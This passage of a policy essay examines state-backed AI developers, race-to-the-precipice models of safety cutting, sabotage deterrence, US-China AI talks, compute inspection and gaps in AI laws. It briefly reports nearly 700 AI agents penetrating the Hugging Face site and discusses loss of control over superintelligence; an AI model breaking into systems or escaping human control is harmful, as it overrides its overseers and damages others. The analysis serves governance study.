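Reflection AI's effort is much more expensive. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded the company in 2024, and it has raised about $4.7 billion from Nvidia and others (Mynavi News, *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む*, 2026). It announced its first open-weight model, Beam, on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on 16 October (Deutscher, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, 2026). Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. After pretraining, Reflection ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 Nvidia chips for four weeks, which used more than four times as many chip-hours as Arcee's whole pretraining run.

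The Beam scores below come from Reflection itself. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) lists them alongside the scores of Beam's Chinese rivals.

| Model | Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | DeepSWE 1.1 (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 80.1 | 44.4 |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | 81.0 | 44.0 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 88.3 | No figure |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.6 | 74.2 |

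Beam is level with GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had already replaced with GLM-5.3, and far behind DeepSeek's lighter model at programming. Reflection's better argument is that Beam performs about as well as GLM-5.2 on difficult reasoning tests with a third to a quarter of the computation. It estimated computation by multiplying twice the number of active parameters by the average length of an answer. GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters, only 1.7 times as many as Beam, so the rest of the saving must come from Beam writing answers about half as long. The formula leaves out the computation needed to read the prompt, which can be considerable when the prompt is a large body of code.

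Reflection has committed to spending more than it has raised. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that it will pay SpaceXAI $150 million a month until the end of 2029 for chips in the Colossus 2 data centre. That comes to $6.3 billion if Reflection pays the full rate from July 2026. SpaceXAI is also a competitor, since it makes Grok. The forecasting company FutureSearch expects Reflection's annual revenue rate to be about $60 million at the end of 2027, enough to pay SpaceXAI for 12 days, and gives it an 11% chance of having the best open-weight model at some point before 2028. Those are one forecaster's guesses, but Reflection will almost certainly need to raise more money.

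Reflection's agreements with the Pentagon and the Energy Department may help it compete with the leading companies, though no public sums are attached to them. US officials have also helped it abroad. Reflection took part in a deal they brokered to build sovereign AI in South Korea, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils open AI model to rival Chinese models*, and they want more such deals to keep Chinese models out. South Korean buyers would get another choice of model, but from an American company that uses chips owned by another American company.

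Poolside, the third of the newer American developers, released its Laguna S 2.1 model in July 2026. Its co-chief executive, Jason Warner, told the Wall Street Journal that there was "a vast, vast degree of want" for capable American open models. If he is right, Poolside should find customers without a government's help. So far, private investors and Nvidia have paid for nearly all the American open-weight models, and the government has mainly offered introductions, data and prestige. In Switzerland, the Emirates and India, public money has made more difference to who can build a model.

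### One shared model or many national ones

If a single government can't keep up, several could pay for one model together. Supporters often mention CERN, the European physics laboratory, which built machines that none of its members could have afforded alone. Sharing saves money because almost all the cost of a model comes before its first use. Ten countries that each train a similar model pay ten times for much the same knowledge, whereas a copy of a shared model costs almost nothing. Each country could then tune its copy for its own language and laws.

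South Korea's new programme, Japan's reported plan and the firm public funding for Europe's gigafactories add up to about $12 billion. That is more than the $9 billion that Epoch AI projected OpenAI would spend on research computing in 2025, though the governments' money is spread over several years and not all of it is for training models. To train a model quickly, however, the governments would have to spend the money in one place, because a training run spread across machines in Seoul, Tokyo and Barcelona would be far slower than one on a single large cluster.

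Somebody would have to host the cluster, and the host's government could order the project to shut out a partner, much as Washington ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners in June 2026. Members would also have to agree on which languages to favour, which uses to forbid and whether armed forces could have a copy. The gigafactory tender has already slipped while European governments sort out their budgets, even though they share institutions for doing so. A shared project might also leave the world with one strong public builder instead of several weak ones. That would be good for competition if the project succeeded, but its members would have nothing to fall back on if it failed.

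A treaty could reduce the risk by giving every member the weights, the training data and the code. Apertus already offers something similar without a treaty. But AI Singapore, which builds on Apertus, must either wait for the universities in Zurich and Lausanne to train the next version or train one itself.

Specialisation is the other way to save money. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes sovereignty as a range from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign suppliers. Under managed interdependence, a country would concentrate on something other countries need and buy the rest. The Netherlands, for example, has ASML, which makes machines that chip factories depend on. A government with a company like that has something to bargain with if a foreign supplier threatens to cut off its models. In 2025 ASML also invested €1.3 billion in another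 European specialist, Mistral, for about 11% of the company.

But the two threats take effect at different speeds. A chip factory that can't buy new machines can keep running its old ones for years, while a ministry cut off from an online model loses it that day. Most countries also have no company like ASML, so specialising would make them depend on another state's model while having little to offer in return.

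## Do more state-backed builders make an AI race more dangerous?

A new builder of frontier AI gives buyers another supplier but also adds a rival for the leading developers, and a developer that fears losing may spend less time making its models safe. The danger a newcomer adds depends mainly on how close it gets to the leaders. Most state-backed builders are too far behind for the leaders to fear losing to them. But a programme that helped the second-best developer catch up with the best could raise the risk even if it added no new builder.

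### A race between two teams

The best-known model of such a race is older than today's language models. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, supposed that several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and that each can speed up by skimping on precautions. Their model has five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ |
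| μ | The highest possible capability; if it is large, skill matters more than risk-taking |
| s | A team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

A team's score is c − s, so more precautions lower its score. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

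Suppose μ and e are both 1, and there are two teams, neither of which knows its own capability or its rival's. Both have safety level s. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of its rival is worth s to that team, so it gains 0.01 × s. But the team already had a one-half chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes disaster more likely, so it loses 0.01 × ½. The gain exceeds the loss whenever s is above one half. Both teams therefore cut safety until s is one half, where the chance of disaster is 50%. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

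With a third team, each has a one-third chance of winning. Cutting corners gains a team as much as before, but the team is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness because another team will probably win. Safety falls to one third and the risk rises to 67%. The general formula is s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

The result changes if every team knows every team's capability. Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5. B could score 0.5 by abandoning all precautions, so A's safety level can be at most 0.3 if it wants to stay ahead, and the risk is 70%. If B had only 0.1, A's safety level could be 0.7. The leader's safety level is the gap between the top two teams divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The capabilities of two random teams differ by a third on average, so the average risk is 67%, compared with 50% when the teams know nothing.

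The next table shows the risk of disaster at full enmity, calculated from the formulas. Each cell gives the risk with two teams, then the risk with three.

| What a team knows | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50%, 67% | 0%, 33% | 0%, 0% |
| Its own capability | 67%, 75% | 33%, 50% | 3.7%, 3.1% |
| Everybody's capability | 67%, 75% | 42%, 53% | 16%, 22% |

A third team usually makes the race more dangerous. It helps only when each team knows its own capability but not the others', and capability matters a great deal (at full enmity, when μ is above about 5). In that case only teams that know they are weak take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

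Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is always safest, but acknowledged that secrecy can hinder the trust that teams need to reach an agreement. Less enmity always lowers the risk, and by a lot. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 in the first example, the two teams take full precautions.

### What the model implies about state programmes

In the model, an added team is as likely to win as any other, which isn't true of most state-backed builders. When teams know each other's capabilities, as they roughly do from test scores, the only gap that affects the top team's safety level is its lead over the second team. Apertus started far behind the leaders, so adding it as the fifteenth or fiftieth team doesn't change that level.

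Government money for an existing builder can matter more than the number of builders. If a government's chips raised team B from 0.5 to 0.7, the gap would shrink to 0.1 and the risk would rise from 70% to 90%, even though there would still be only two teams. By the same logic, helping the leader reduces the risk because a larger lead gives it more room to take precautions. A government that believes its own companies are ahead has a motive to accept this conclusion, but it holds only if the leader uses its advantage for safety.

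The model doesn't include buyers. But a large military contract makes winning more valuable, so a state that trains no AI of its own can still give companies a reason to hurry.

### Where states don't fit

In the model, each team feels the same enmity towards every other, whereas Britain would mind an American success much less than a Chinese one. Each team's capability is also fixed, but states can raise their own by spending more and lower a rival's by refusing to sell it chips. The first team to finish takes everything in the model, but in practice a state that loses can distil the winner's AI system or download an open one a few months later, which should make losing less frightening.

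Readers on the forum LessWrong raised two more problems in a discussion collected under *ai arms race*. One argued that developers have to make their systems safe in some respects for them to work at all, which is true of a weapon that might fire on its owner's troops. Another wanted to add a government regulator to the model. A state that builds AI would then both compete in the race and set its rules.

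*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to earlier race models, so the team with the highest score is more likely, but not certain, to win. In this model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a team much more likely to win. Teams have more reason to take risks when they learn they are evenly matched, and less when they learn they are far apart. Publishing test scores could therefore make a lopsided race safer but a close one more dangerous.

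Trager and colleagues, in *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (2022), examined what happens when safety becomes easier to achieve. Developers may keep the improvement as extra safety, or they may use it to push performance further, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. In some cases, the total risk rises. A public laboratory that shared its safety research with everyone would probably do some good, but it couldn't count on the leading developers to use that research to reduce risk.

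### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. The commission reasoned that AGI would give its owner an enormous advantage and that China might get it first, so the United States should use the state's resources to get there sooner. This is still the commission's best-known statement on AI, though its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) also covers the AI "tech stack".

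The commission wanted much of the money to go to AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multi-year contracts. Despite the comparison with Los Alamos, the government would mainly have provided funding, and the programme might not have added any new builders. Trump's Genesis Mission made the same comparison a year later but did not adopt the goal of AGI.

Critics replied that the commission offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI, and that an American crash programme could persuade it to start. Supporters of a race tend to answer that China will try regardless. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this case in November 2026, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent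 says* (2026). If such models exist, they are a better reason to improve defences than to reach AGI quickly, since a faster American programme doesn't take them away from anyone.

### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, an Oxford research organisation, asked in 2024 whether the West would be safer with a single AGI project. The obvious advantage is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would stop racing one another. If three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and there is full enmity between them, the leader is 0.1 ahead and the risk is 90%. If the top two merge and keep a capability of 0.9, their lead over the third team is 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%.

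Hadshar and Davidson nonetheless tentatively opposed a merger. A single project run with the government might alarm China into a bigger effort, and if the third team rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in response, the risk would be back at 90%. They also weren't sure whether a merger would make the weights easier or harder to protect from theft. The deciding factor for them was the danger of giving one project so much power.

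Supporters of a single project can object that several companies will never voluntarily slow down together. But a government strong enough to merge the companies could also make them all follow the same safety rules, which would bring some of the benefit of a merger without creating a monopoly. A merger would still make it easier to stop quickly, because one manager can halt one training run in an afternoon, while rules take time to write and companies look for ways around them.

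An international project might alarm China less, particularly if China could join. Hadshar and her colleague Will MacAskill have suggested Intelsat as a model. Governments founded it in 1964 to run communications satellites together, and members had votes roughly in proportion to their stakes, so the United States began with a majority. A similar majority might attract Washington to an international AI project, but China would be unlikely to join on those terms.

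### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on deterrence rather than change the number of projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that sees a rival close to building AI that could dominate it has a strong motive to stop the project. It can do so because a training run depends on thousands of machines, a power supply and a cooling system, and a cyberattack on any of them could ruin months of work. Each state knows that the others can do this, so none rushes to build AI that would let it dominate them.

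The name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The three insist they are analysing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks. They also suggest ways to keep that situation stable, such as telling rivals in advance which actions would provoke which responses.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weakest on what would provoke an attack. A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, whereas a dangerous training run looks much like an ordinary one from outside. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has set out changes the proposal would need to meet the normal conditions for deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race because it would slow both sides down, but doubts that it could halt progress for good and warns that it might lead to military escalation. If AI projects became able to resist hacking and sabotage,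 the only remaining threat would be missiles, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable.

Defenders can reply that states will have these motives with or without a doctrine, so it is better to agree on limits beforehand. That is partly persuasive, but the doctrine also gives states a reason to hide their projects, and state-run projects are often easier to hide than private ones. Attacking a government laboratory is also closer to an act of war than attacking a company's data centre, even if both contain the same machines.

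*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in fighting, because either side might come to see losing access to Taiwan's chip factories as losing the race.

### Prisoners or partners

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state that cares most about its survival should avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) if it can. It starts from two assumptions usually made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, a rival about to lose the race has good reason to attack, and the racers have good reason to neglect control of their own systems. The paper adds that the winner's success would endanger liberal democracy.

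Their claim is that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The difference can come down to one number. In this illustration, a higher figure is better for the first state:

| The first state's choice | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so promises to hold back are worthless without enforcement. In the trust dilemma, a side whose rival holds back scores 4 by also holding back but only 3 by racing, because the winner might lose control of what it builds. If the rival races, holding back scores 0 and racing scores 1. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back scores 4p on average and racing scores 1 + 2p, so holding back is better when p is above one half.

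The disagreement is about whether that number is 5 or 3. A leader who thinks superintelligence will be easy to control will put it at 5, and arguments about trust won't help. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But even a government that accepts the 3 needs evidence that its rival is holding back, or p will stay too low.

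### Who would have to slow down

On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote the sabotage proposal with two others, published an essay urging researchers to leave the "default path". He said it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

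Trump has refused. He says the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" AI, which he calls "almost completely good", though he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it". In these circumstances, a company that slowed down alone would mostly just lose customers to the others.

If the president changed his mind, a slowdown would at first need few participants, because nearly all the leading developers are companies in the United States and China. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly a government can act on a company under its jurisdiction. Public laboratories are even easier to stop, because a ministry can withdraw their budget or computing time without a new law. But a government may be unwilling to stop them. If it has promised voters a national model, it will find halting one embarrassing, and a defence ministry will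 ask what happens if the other side cheats.

State-backed builders in other countries would matter more the longer a pause lasted. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third each year, the number of B200 chips needed to match Grok 4 in 90 days would fall from 71,000 to about 7,900 after two years, fewer than the US Energy Department plans for Equinox alone. Methods would keep improving during a pause, though perhaps more slowly if the leading developers stopped their experiments. A long pause would therefore have to include Europe, the Gulf states, South Korea and anyone else with a large public supercomputer.

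Most of these countries depend on American chips, so the US government could sell chips only to those that agree to restrain their AI development. China is the obvious exception, and it is trying to reduce its need for American chips.

### What the United States and China have agreed

After weeks of calls from technology leaders and politicians for stricter regulation, the US and Chinese governments announced in late September 2026 that they would hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had led a first round of talks in the United States that month, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話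 登場*.

Bessent said in November that the next round would cover direct alerts about serious incidents and the sharing of test methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

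Somebody has to decide what counts as an incident, and experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested several answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models penetrated the Hugging Face site. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that anything involving control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

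Triolo also pointed out that each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents, because it can't warn other governments about incidents it doesn't know about. A state laboratory removes that step because it is already part of the government. But if the laboratory belongs to the armed forces, warning a rival would also reveal what they were building, so officials might be tempted to delay in the hope that the warning proves unnecessary.

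Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. A moment later he spoke only of "major military actions", which is much narrower and could exclude a single drone strike. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the summit produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

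The second round of talks was due on 27 November. It isn't clear whether it took place or what it produced. The two presidents are to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, suspects that September's results were already close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

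Competition over chips has meanwhile intensified. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent abroad. China threatened countermeasures but then extended its pause on export curbs for minerals such as gallium.

In the race model, such restrictions lower the risk by widening the leader's lead but raise it by increasing enmity. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety level is then 0.6 and the risk is 40%. If the restrictions widen the lead to 0.4 but raise enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.5 and the risk rises to 50%. The risk can therefore rise even when the lead grows, but the example can't show whether the actual restrictions help, because nobody can measure enmity on such a scale.

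### Are states harder to check than companies?

An agreement to slow down would need inspectors who could find large clusters of chips and learn what they were being used for. The largest clusters can be found by the power they draw. Records of chip sales also help, but they miss a good deal. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that the Institute for Progress had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. Under that forecast, an inspector who counted only the legally acquired chips inside China would see little more than three-fifths of the total. Rented chips are less of a problem than smuggled ones, since the foreign data-centre owner at least knows who its customer is.

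In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way for inspectors to learn what AI chips are doing. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it is training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would compare snapshots from a random sample of chips with the record and repeat small parts of the training to check that the record is accurate.

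If a tenth of a site's chips are secretly working on a forbidden model, inspectors need to take snapshots from only 44 randomly chosen chips to have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The method works only at sites the inspectors know about, and only if the owner can't tamper with the snapshots.

Companies are in some ways easier to inspect than military laboratories. They answer to regulators and courts, they need customers, and their employees can resign and talk to newspapers. A military laboratory can classify its records and prosecute staff who reveal them. It may also have a legitimate reason to keep foreigners away from a computer. Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan, for example, runs simulations of nuclear weapons. But a civilian institution as open as the Swiss supercomputing centre is easier to inspect than almost any company.

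States have the advantage that they can bind themselves by treaty and open their territory, including private property, to inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors spent years at the gates of a Utah plant owned by a private company, Hercules, while American inspectors did the same at a Soviet factory in Votkinsk. A similar arrangement for data centres would cover companies and public laboratories, if both governments wanted it.

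But inspectors at Votkinsk could measure every railway wagon big enough to hold a missile, whereas a finished AI model fits on a few disks and a state can copy it to a military network in an afternoon. Inspectors could therefore check whether a state was training a larger model much more easily than they could check what it was doing with the models it already had.

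## Who can hold a state-backed builder to account?

Foreign inspectors can't enter a data centre until governments sign a treaty, so for now only its own country's laws, courts and officials can check a state-backed builder. Lawmakers wrote most new AI laws with large private companies in mind. These laws may not cover a state-backed builder that uses too little computing power, earns too little, works only for the armed forces or belongs to a higher level of government that the lawmakers can't regulate.

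### What the European exclusion covers

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. The national-security exemption in Article 2(3), as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems that organisations sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It applies to any type of organisation, so a private contractor gets the same exemption as the ministry that hires it.

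The word "exclusively" limits the exemption considerably. If the French army used a system that runs on a Mistral model to plan supplies, and the French police used the same system to look for suspects, the Act would apply only to the police's use. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* justifies the exemption on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better framework for defence.

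In practice, it is harder to separate national security, which the Act exempts, from ordinary policing, which it regulates. Tracking a suspected terrorist cell could be either. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog notes this difficulty and argues that the exemption departs from earlier EU case law. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security, so a future ruling could narrow the exemption.

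The clause mentions systems but not general-purpose models, for which the Act sets separate duties. These apply to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the text in INNOQ's *Article 2*. The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so a university or ministry that publishes a model has the same duties as a company. Providers must document the model, inform the firms that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open models are usually exempt from the first two duties.

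The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The EU consortium EUROPA could in theory do about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP with its computing prize, so it would cross this threshold if it used a little over half of that to train one model. Apertus was trained with about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

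A state that never releases its model can avoid oversight under the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the Act doesn't cover research and development before release. If an intelligence agency trained a model, kept it on its own network and used it only for national security, the Commission would have no power over any stage of the work.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, similarly excludes AI that serves only defence or national security. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI doesn't cover national defence, and it lets its members exempt national security.

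### Three American states and one threshold

California, New York and Illinois have passed the main American laws on frontier developers. All three laws apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and put heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI.

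| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | The same | The same |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | Above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lawful federal activity | Left out of "catastrophic risk" | The same | The same |

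The compute threshold alone excludes nearly every state-backed builder. Arcee's Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a seventy-seventh of the threshold, and no model that a public institution is known to have trained comes close to it either. Lawmakers reasonably set the threshold high to spare small companies, but a model can therefore be important to a government and still be too small for these laws to cover.

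Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about risks from models it uses internally, about every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

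California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects the federal government in several ways. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. But it excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A company therefore has to consider whether a terrorist could use its model to make a weapon, but not whether the Pentagon could lawfully use it in an attack that kills hundreds.

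SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a federal contract. If a Pentagon contract forbade a company to publish anything about a military version of its model, the company wouldn't have to publish a report on that version. Even without such a term, the company could redact parts of the report to protect national security, though it would have to keep the full text for five years.

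Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes exemptions for universities doing academic research and for Empire AI, a research computing consortium that New York helps to fund. Organisations that only license or host other people's models aren't frontier developers under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so a government can do either without taking on duties under the Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final version dropped an earlier draft's coverage of distilled models.

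Illinois would be the most interesting test case, because Argonne National Laboratory is there. Solstice, the 100,000-chip machine planned for Argonne, could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 13 days. The Energy Department's ten Office of Science laboratories share an operating budget of $9.8 billion, an average of nearly $1 billion each, so Argonne might also meet the revenue test if federal funding counts as revenue. But under the US Constitution, a state can't regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress allows it. Illinois could argue that it can regulate Argonne because a contractor runs the lab, and contractors have less immunity than the government, but I doubt it would win if the model was for federal use.

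Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law sets requirements for the auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and published reports. A developer can follow a federal standard instead only if it is at least as strict on incident reporting, catastrophic risks and audits (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). No federal standard seems to meet that test yet.

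In principle, these laws also apply to foreign builders. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they cover any developer whose models people in those states can use. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory trained a large enough model and published the weights, it could be required to report incidents to Illinois, though it's hard to see how the state would enforce that.

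### What binds the Pentagon in late 2026

The main US rules on AI in national security come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It replaced NSM-25, a Biden-era memorandum from 2024, and its accompanying guidance (Edwards, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, 2026). A companion memorandum, NSPM-12, sets the cybersecurity rules for the same agencies' systems.

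The old guidance listed prohibited uses, such as taking people out of decisions on using nuclear weapons. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that NSPM-11 removed this framework and gives agencies little idea of how to protect people's rights.

NSPM-11 prohibits using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. But banning unlawful surveillance adds nothing to existing law, whereas the old list could rule out uses that a court might have allowed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption.

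The administration says responsibility runs through the chain of command. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises systems that are "steerable" and "controllable", with clear lines of accountability under the Constitution. An officer who misuses a model answers to a superior, who answers to the defence secretary, who answers to the president. This works well against a rogue officer but helps little if the improper order comes from the top.

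Suppliers have less room to resist than before. *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026) quotes the requirement that no entity may "disable, degrade, or modify" a system that the military depends on without prior approval. Mondaq reports that agency heads must also end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. The first rule is easy to defend, because an army needs its software to keep working in battle. Under the second, a company could lose its agreements because of its conduct elsewhere, including its public arguments.

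A separate order of 2 June set up a government review of frontier models before their release. Participation is voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump cancelled an earlier signing because he feared the text would get in the way of America's lead over China. A model built only for the military has no public release, so this review may never apply to it.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before the military fields them, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

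Much military AI falls outside the directive. It doesn't apply to cyber weapons, and a language model that ranks targets for an officer isn't an autonomous weapon, even if the officer approves each suggestion in a few seconds. In NSPM-11, the president told the defence secretary to update the directive, and it's unclear whether the secretary has finished. The secretary can change the directive without a vote in Congress, and the next president can replace NSPM-11 the same way.

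### Four builders under the same rules

The table applies these rules to four builders. It assumes that Argonne trains a large model on Solstice, which the laboratory hasn't announced.

| Builder | EU AI Act | The three state laws | NSPM-11 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory: Argonne | Outside unless it releases the model in the EU | Probably outside, because the work is federal | Covers only national-security work | Outside, because it isn't part of the Pentagon |
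| Small company working for the state: Arcee, with Genesis-Science-1 | Inside if it offers the model in the EU, with lighter duties for open models | Almost certainly outside, because it uses too little computing power | Outside, because the project is civilian science | Outside, because it builds no weapon |
| Large company with a military version: Anthropic, with Claude Gov | Commercial Claude inside; Claude Gov outside, because only US agencies use it | Company inside, but the federal exceptions may hide much about Claude Gov | Reaches it through contracts | Binds the Pentagon, and only if Claude becomes part of an autonomous weapon |
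| European consortium: EUROPA | Inside once it releases the model | Outside, because its prize provides only about a fifth of the threshold | Outside, because it is foreign | Outside, because it is foreign |

Argonne would have by far the most powerful computer of the three state-backed projects, and perhaps the fewest legal duties to publish anything about its model. EUROPA, which will find it hard to match the computing power used to train GPT-4, has the clearest duties to publish.

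If Arcee sold a version of its model to the Pentagon, the contract would make it subject to NSPM-11, but it would still have no obligations under California's AI law. The state laws apply based on size and revenue, so they cover a huge model that writes advertisements but not a small one that picks targets.

### Congress, auditors and inspectors

A builder outside the AI laws still depends on a budget, which in a democracy a legislature has to approve. Congress has refused money the White House wanted for the Energy Department's AI office. It has also used the annual defence authorisation acts to demand information. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives its review of such a weapon. The 2026 act also created a team to assess the Pentagon's AI models and a committee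 to study far more advanced AI. The committee must report to Congress by the end of January 2027.

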